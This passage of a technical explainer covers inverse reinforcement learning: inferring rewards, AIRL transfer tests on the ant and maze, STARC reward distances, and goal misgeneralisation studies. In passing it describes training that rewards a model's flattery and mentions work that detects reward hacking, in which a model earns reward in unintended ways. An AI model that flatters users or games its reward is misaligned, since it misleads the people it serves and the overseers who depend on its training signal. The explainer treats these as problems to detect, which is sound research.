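where π is the trained model and ε is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the earlier model gave a frank answer 80% of the time and a flattering one 20% of the time, and training changed this to 40% and 60%. With ε = 1, the reward for flattery was higher by log(3) − log(0.5) = 1.79. An observer who looked only at the trained model would put the difference at log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41.

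Because the constant is unknown, rewards for answers to different prompts can't be compared. The formula also assumes that training found the best policy, which it rarely does exactly. Answers that both versions almost never give are hard to score, because the observer would need a huge number of samples to see them. An observer with access to the models' probabilities can calculate the scores of such answers directly, but only for answers the observer thinks to check.

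Even a perfect reconstruction shows only what training rewarded. If the people comparing answers liked flattery, IRL will find a reward for flattery, even if no one intended it. IRL is still useful for finding faults. *IR³* (2026) applies a form of it to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers didn't want. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) proposes a Bayesian framework for checking a language model's objectives.

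### Learning from similar cases

A system that knows a few of someone's values can guess others by similarity. If a person objects to a robot stealing sweets, the robot should expect them to object to other thefts. How well this works depends on whether the robot and the person consider the same things similar. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) calls this agreement representational alignment and tests whether it helps.

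They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people to rate how moral each one was and how similar the actions were to each other. They also collected similarity scores from more than a dozen language models. A simple learning program used one model's scores at a time. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose from a random selection of actions and received a noisy version of the human moral rating for its choice. It learned from 25 of the actions and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

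Programs with more human-like similarity scores chose better actions in both phases, and chose fewer that people had rated as immoral. The result also held for other values, including honesty and fairness, with ratings averaged over 20 people. But for one of the ten values, the difficulty of an action, human-like scores gave no significant advantage on the new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends so much on who is doing the action.

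Their theory helps to explain the result. Suppose the program knows two actions that people rated 40 and 30 points below neutral. Let k be the similarity between those two, and c the similarity of a new action to each of them, on a scale where identical actions score 1. The predicted rating, relative to neutral, is

c × (−40 − 30) / (1 + k)

With c at 0.6 and k at 0.5, the prediction is −28. If the program wrongly sets c to 0.2, the prediction rises to −9, and the program may try something harmful. An equal error in k, setting it to 0.1, lowers the prediction to −38. Correctly judging how new actions relate to old ones therefore matters more than judging how the old ones relate to each other.

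The evidence has some weaknesses. A language model with human-like similarity scores may also be better in other ways, which could explain its performance. Wynn and colleagues also ran over 2,300 simulations in which they corrupted the scores directly, and performance fell as expected. However, they had calculated the uncorrupted scores from the moral ratings themselves, so those scores already contained information about the correct answers. The program also received ratings, so it never had to infer anyone's values from their behaviour.

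### Outcomes that nobody has lived through

All 50 actions came from the same part of one data set about justice, so even the new ones resembled the others. For an action unlike anything in the program's data, c is zero, and the formula predicts a neutral rating however terrible the action is. Good results on the 25 held-out actions don't show how well the program would rate such an action.

Language models have more to draw on, because novelists, engineers and governments have written about many events that have never happened. De Font-Reaulx had objected that statistical prediction has no precedents for such events. A language model can also break an unfamiliar outcome into familiar consequences. If asked about a nasal spray that doesn't exist yet, it could estimate what people would expect the spray to do and how much they dislike the flu, which are the two inputs to de Font-Reaulx's causal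 formula.

A model still has to separate what people value from what they believe. If many people write that the flu shot isn't worth having because they think it doesn't work, a model that learns only their conclusion will wrongly predict that they would still refuse it after learning that it works. What people write about an imagined event can also differ from how they would judge it if it happened. If the event has never happened, a test can show at most that the model agrees with people's predictions about themselves.

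Common values may also differ from a particular person's values. If half of a group rates an outcome 90 and the other half rates it 10, the average is 50, a rating no one gave. De Font-Reaulx mentions a proposal by Earp and colleagues to predict what incapacitated patients would want. A language model may predict very well what most people would choose in such a patient's position, but a doctor has to decide for one patient, who can no longer say whether the prediction is right.

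## Testing whether the inferred values carry over

A doctor can't check such a prediction with the patient. In most other cases, we can test whether inferred values carry over, but only in a situation that differs from the one where the demonstrator acted.

### Success in training proves little

Fu, Luo and Levine ran the best-known tests of this kind in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In one, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant learned to run forwards, and then lost the use of its two front legs. In the other, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. It had to go around a wall on the left during training, but the wall was moved for the test so that the only way around was on the right.

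The table compares three ways of learning from an expert. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) copies the expert's behaviour. The other two are versions of adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues proposed. Both infer a reward, which depends on the state and action in one version and on the state alone in the other. Higher scores are better. The first column comes from a separate benchmark of plain imitation.

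| Method | Ordinary ant | Disabled ant | Changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, keeping the copied policy | 1,358.7 | −58.8 | −29.9 |
| AIRL, reward for state and action | 1,238.6 | −41.4 | −31.2 |
| AIRL, reward for state only | 1,089.3 | 130.3 | −8.82 |
| Training on the true reward | 1,537.9 | 315.5 | −8.45 |

The state-only reward ranks last of the three in the first column, but it was the only one that got the disabled ant to move forwards, and it did almost as well as the true reward in the maze. Even a perfect match in the training environment would show only that a reward belongs to the feasible set, which also contains rewards that fail elsewhere.

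Holding back some of the demonstrations for testing doesn't solve this. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a test set can only show that a reward is accurate in situations like those in the set. An agent that optimises the reward will move into other situations.

### Scoring by the true reward

To run a test like that of Fu and colleagues, a researcher trains an expert on a known reward and hides that reward from the IRL algorithm. The researcher then changes the environment, trains a new agent there on the inferred reward, and scores the agent's behaviour by the true reward. The changes should match those expected in use. Fu and colleagues changed only the transition law, so their results don't show whether an inferred reward carries over to a new discount factor or to an outcome the expert never encountered.

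The last row of the table gives the scores that the same training algorithm reached with the true reward, which are needed to interpret the other results. The inferred reward got the disabled ant moving, but the ant's score of 130.3 was only 41% of the 315.5 reached with the true reward. In the maze, the two rewards led to nearly the same score.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object that this kind of test takes a lot of computation and that a low score may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. The expert is also usually simulated and chooses much as the IRL algorithm assumes, whereas Skalse and Abate note that data from people differ observably from data generated with the standard behaviour models. A method can therefore misread people even if it passes every simulated test.

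### Why the state-only reward transferred

AIRL trains a network called a discriminator to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. The network gives the probability that a step came from the expert as

D = exp(f) / [ exp(f) + π(a | s) ]

where π is the agent's policy and f is a learned function. Once the agent behaves exactly like the expert, the discriminator can only guess, so D is ½ and f equals log π(a | s). This is the log-probability reward again, and it favours whatever the expert did. In the changed maze, it drew the agent towards the blocked passage.

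To avoid this, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

The terms with h have the form of potential shaping. If nothing in the environment is random and the true reward depends only on the state, then g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value function plus a constant. A planner in a new environment keeps g and discards h. In small, randomly generated problems with 16 states, g matched the true reward. After the transition law changed, planning with an inferred reward that also depended on the action did only slightly better than acting at random.

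Restricting the reward to states was not sufficient by itself. An older adversarial method that evaluated whole trajectories failed both transfer tests with a state-only reward, though it had trouble learning even the ordinary ant task. The restriction can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On the simulated halfcheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 when the reward depended on states and actions, but 892 when it depended on states alone.

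The theory also requires the environment's states to be linked. Two states are directly linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and every state must be linked to every other, either directly or through a chain of links. This condition is enough when each action has one certain outcome, but not when outcomes are random. In the first of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-state environments, the states are linked but actions don't affect what happens next, so the demonstrations contain no information about a reward that depends only on the state.

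*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces this requirement with a condition on P, the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy. The rank of P − I, where I is the identity matrix, must be one less than the number of states. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) proves that large random environments almost always meet this condition.

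But the two-state environment also meets this condition, so meeting it doesn't guarantee transfer. The proof averages over the expert's actions, which removes the comparison between actions that would reveal the reward. Rolland and colleagues use a condition that does work for demonstrators who differ only in patience. It requires the available actions to differ enough in where they lead.

The experiments in the two 2024 papers are more useful than the theory. They repeated the maze and ant tests and added harder mazes and an ant with legs twice as long. Transfer depended heavily on the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL. The best results came from inferring the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the agent's latest behaviour, and then training the new agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience. In all five tests, this combination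 performed almost as well as training on the true reward. Inferring the reward with SAC led to poor transfer.

The first paper attributes the poor transfer of AIRL with SAC to SAC's entropy bonus, and the second attributes it to noise from reusing old data. The first explanation is doubtful, because AIRL's objective already contains an entropy term. Whatever the reason, some earlier studies that found poor transfer had used SAC inside AIRL, so their results may be due more to SAC than to AIRL itself.

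Other researchers have kept or relaxed these assumptions. *f-IRL* (2020) keeps both the state-only reward and the linked states. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) aims for a transferable reward that also depends on actions. Fu and colleagues had proved that, when the true reward depends only on the state, no reward that depends on actions can transfer to every environment, so any success would be limited to some environments. In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the method learns from demonstrations of many tasks, gets one demonstration of a new task, and then has to reach the same goal under changed dynamics. MPAIL2's transfer results are a different kind of evidence, because the robots learned a new reward for each new task.

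### Measuring the distance between rewards

A researcher who knows the true reward can also compare it with the inferred one directly, without training an agent. Simply subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because doubling every reward changes all the numbers but none of the choices. STARC, which stands for standardised reward comparison, removes such differences first. One version starts by replacing each reward R with

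c(s, a) = average over s′ of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ] − V(s)

where V gives the value of each state under R for an agent that chooses at random. This step removes potential shaping and redistribution. The next step divides c by its length, treating it as a list of numbers, so that scale no longer matters. The last step measures the distance between the two lists. With ordinary Euclidean length, the largest possible distance is 2, and halving it gives the familiar scale from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking). Rewards at right angles to each other are about 0.71 apart.

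The distance depends on the transition law, as the pond shows. The table gives c for the two actions at the cottage (it is zero for both lanes):

| Reward | Ice, January | Path, January | Ice, March | Path, March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 9.8 for crossing, wet or dry | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The distance between these rewards is 0 in January and 1 in March, so a small distance in the training environment is no evidence of transfer. The researcher has to compute the distance using the transition law of the environment where the reward will be applied. The pond gives such extreme values because it has only one choice that matters, so two rewards there either agree or disagree completely, unless one is indifferent. Larger environments give values in between.

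EPIC, an older distance, doesn't depend on the transition law. But it can't remove redistribution, so it treats two rewards as different even when they rank every policy in the environment the same way.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance limits the harm from using the wrong reward. Suppose the inferred reward rates one policy at least as highly as another. By the true reward, choosing the first instead of the second loses at most

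U × distance × (best possible total − worst possible total)

where U is a constant for the environment. They also prove that a large distance always allows a large loss for some pair of policies. Both results measure the loss against what is at stake. With γ at 0.99 in January, the reward that puts the credit at the fork is at distance 1 from the true reward, but following it costs a walker only 0.1, because the two routes are worth 9.8 and 9.9.

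They also compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. Estimating the distance from samples was less successful. In Reacher, the simulated arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when it should have been 0. The estimate for a reward and its exact opposite was 1.71 instead of 2. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, so a researcher can use them to compare candidates but shouldn't rely much on a single value. Researchers can check an estimator by shaping a known reward and estimating the distance between the two versions, which should be 0.

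### Looking for disagreement

Nobody knows a real person's true reward, but an observer can take several rewards that fit the person's behaviour equally well, plan with each one in the new environment, and see whether the plans agree. An observer who knows the transition law can use potential shaping and redistribution to turn one such reward into many others. Running the same IRL algorithm repeatedly is a poor substitute, because it may choose among the rewards by the same convention and return the same one every time.

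A few samples can miss a serious disagreement. In the earlier example, an action leads to B or C with equal chance and is worth 5, the alternative is worth 4, and rewards lie between 0 and 10. If the chance of B rises to 65%, the action is still better unless B is worth less than 1.67, which is true for a sixth of B's possible values. If five samples are drawn uniformly at random from those values, there is a 40% chance that the action is better under all of them. With twenty samples, the chance is 3%.

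The observer can use disagreement among the samples to decide which choices to watch next. The observer can sometimes predict this disagreement from the rank and principal-angle checks, before anyone collects demonstrations. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the samples rely on the same behaviour model and the same assumptions about what the person believes.

### Watching people in the new situation

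The most direct test with people is to see what they choose in the new situation. The observer should write down beforehand what each candidate reward predicts and look where the predictions differ most. With Boltzmann choice and β = 1, the true reward predicts that 5% of March walkers will cross the ice, while the wet-or-dry reward predicts 69%. If the first three walkers all take the path, the odds shift towards the true reward by a factor of 29. Observing more walkers in January wouldn't shift the odds at all, because both rewards predict the same choices then.

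People's beliefs can spoil this test. Walkers who haven't heard about the thaw will cross in March too, and an observer might take this as support for the wet-or-dry reward. The observer can tell the walkers about the ice first, or ask how safe they think it is. Putting up a signpost to the shop would also show whether the walkers were just short-sighted.

When a situation is dangerous or has never occurred, the observer can only ask people what they would choose. Even imperfect answers are a better test than more data from the old situation.

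### When the agent has learned another goal

Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will pursue the right goal. Fu and colleagues trained a new AIRL agent in each changed environment, so it could learn by trial and error what the reward favoured there. But an agent that is trained once and then used in new environments may remain competent while pursuing a different goal from the one its training rewarded, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

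In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how training shapes such goals. They trained 298 agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two goals, one after the other, and some mazes also contained a distractor that gave no reward. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 different pairs and 100 attempts at each.

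Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. These scores predicted the preferred object in 90% of the pairs they had held back, leaving out near-ties, so the agents were not choosing randomly. Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

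After training on a second goal, agents also continued to value features of the first, even if the second didn't share them. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more and learned less about the second goal's new features.

Brown and Young predicted much of this from the training history alone. Their model describes each agent's values with ten numbers, which change during simulated training, and uses the same 57 fitted settings for every agent. It identified the preferred object in 79% to 88% of cases, depending on how they counted attempts that reached neither object. A version that used only the last goal did worse, at 72% to 77%. Ignoring the order of the goals made little difference.

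The programmers wrote the reward, so errors in inferring it can't explain these preferences. However, in most of the tests the reward did not determine which object the agent should prefer. An agent trained on red crosses, for example, had never been rewarded for a black cross or a red ring. Several goals fitted the training equally well, as with Armstrong's smiling faces. The study covers one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent. The preference for shape probably reflects the type of network.

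A researcher can tell a wrong reward from a wrongly learned goal by scoring the agent's behaviour with both the reward it trained on and the true reward. Suppose an agent that learned to cross the pond in January keeps crossing in March. If it trained on the wet-or-dry reward, crossing still earns the maximum of 9.8 by that reward, but only 6 by the true one. The agent is maximising the reward it trained on, so that reward is wrong. If it trained on the true reward, crossing earns 6 when it could have earned 9, so the reward is not the problem.

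In the second case, the researcher can train a new agent in March on the same reward. If the new agent takes the path, the old one had learned something else in January, perhaps a fixed habit or a goal such as getting onto the ice. Tests like Brown and Young's, which separate features that always occurred together in training, can help identify what the old agent learned. If the new agent also crosses, the training algorithm probably can't find the best policy, and an exact planner would show whether that is the cause.

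| Symptom in the new situation | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| A newly trained agent scores well by the inferred reward but badly by the true one | The inferred reward is wrong | Measure the STARC distance under the new transition law |
| A newly trained agent does badly even with the true reward | The training algorithm | Try an exact planner or another algorithm |
| A newly trained agent does well, but one trained earlier competently pursues something else | Goal misgeneralisation | Separate features that always occurred together in training |
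| Rewards that fit the behaviour equally well lead to different plans | The demonstrations vary too little | Watch people make a choice on which the plans differ |
| Those rewards lead to the same plan, but people choose differently | A wrong behaviour model or belief model | Tell people the facts and see whether their choices change |
| Predictions fail only when a new kind of outcome is possible | Nobody has reacted to that outcome | Ask people about the outcome and its consequences |
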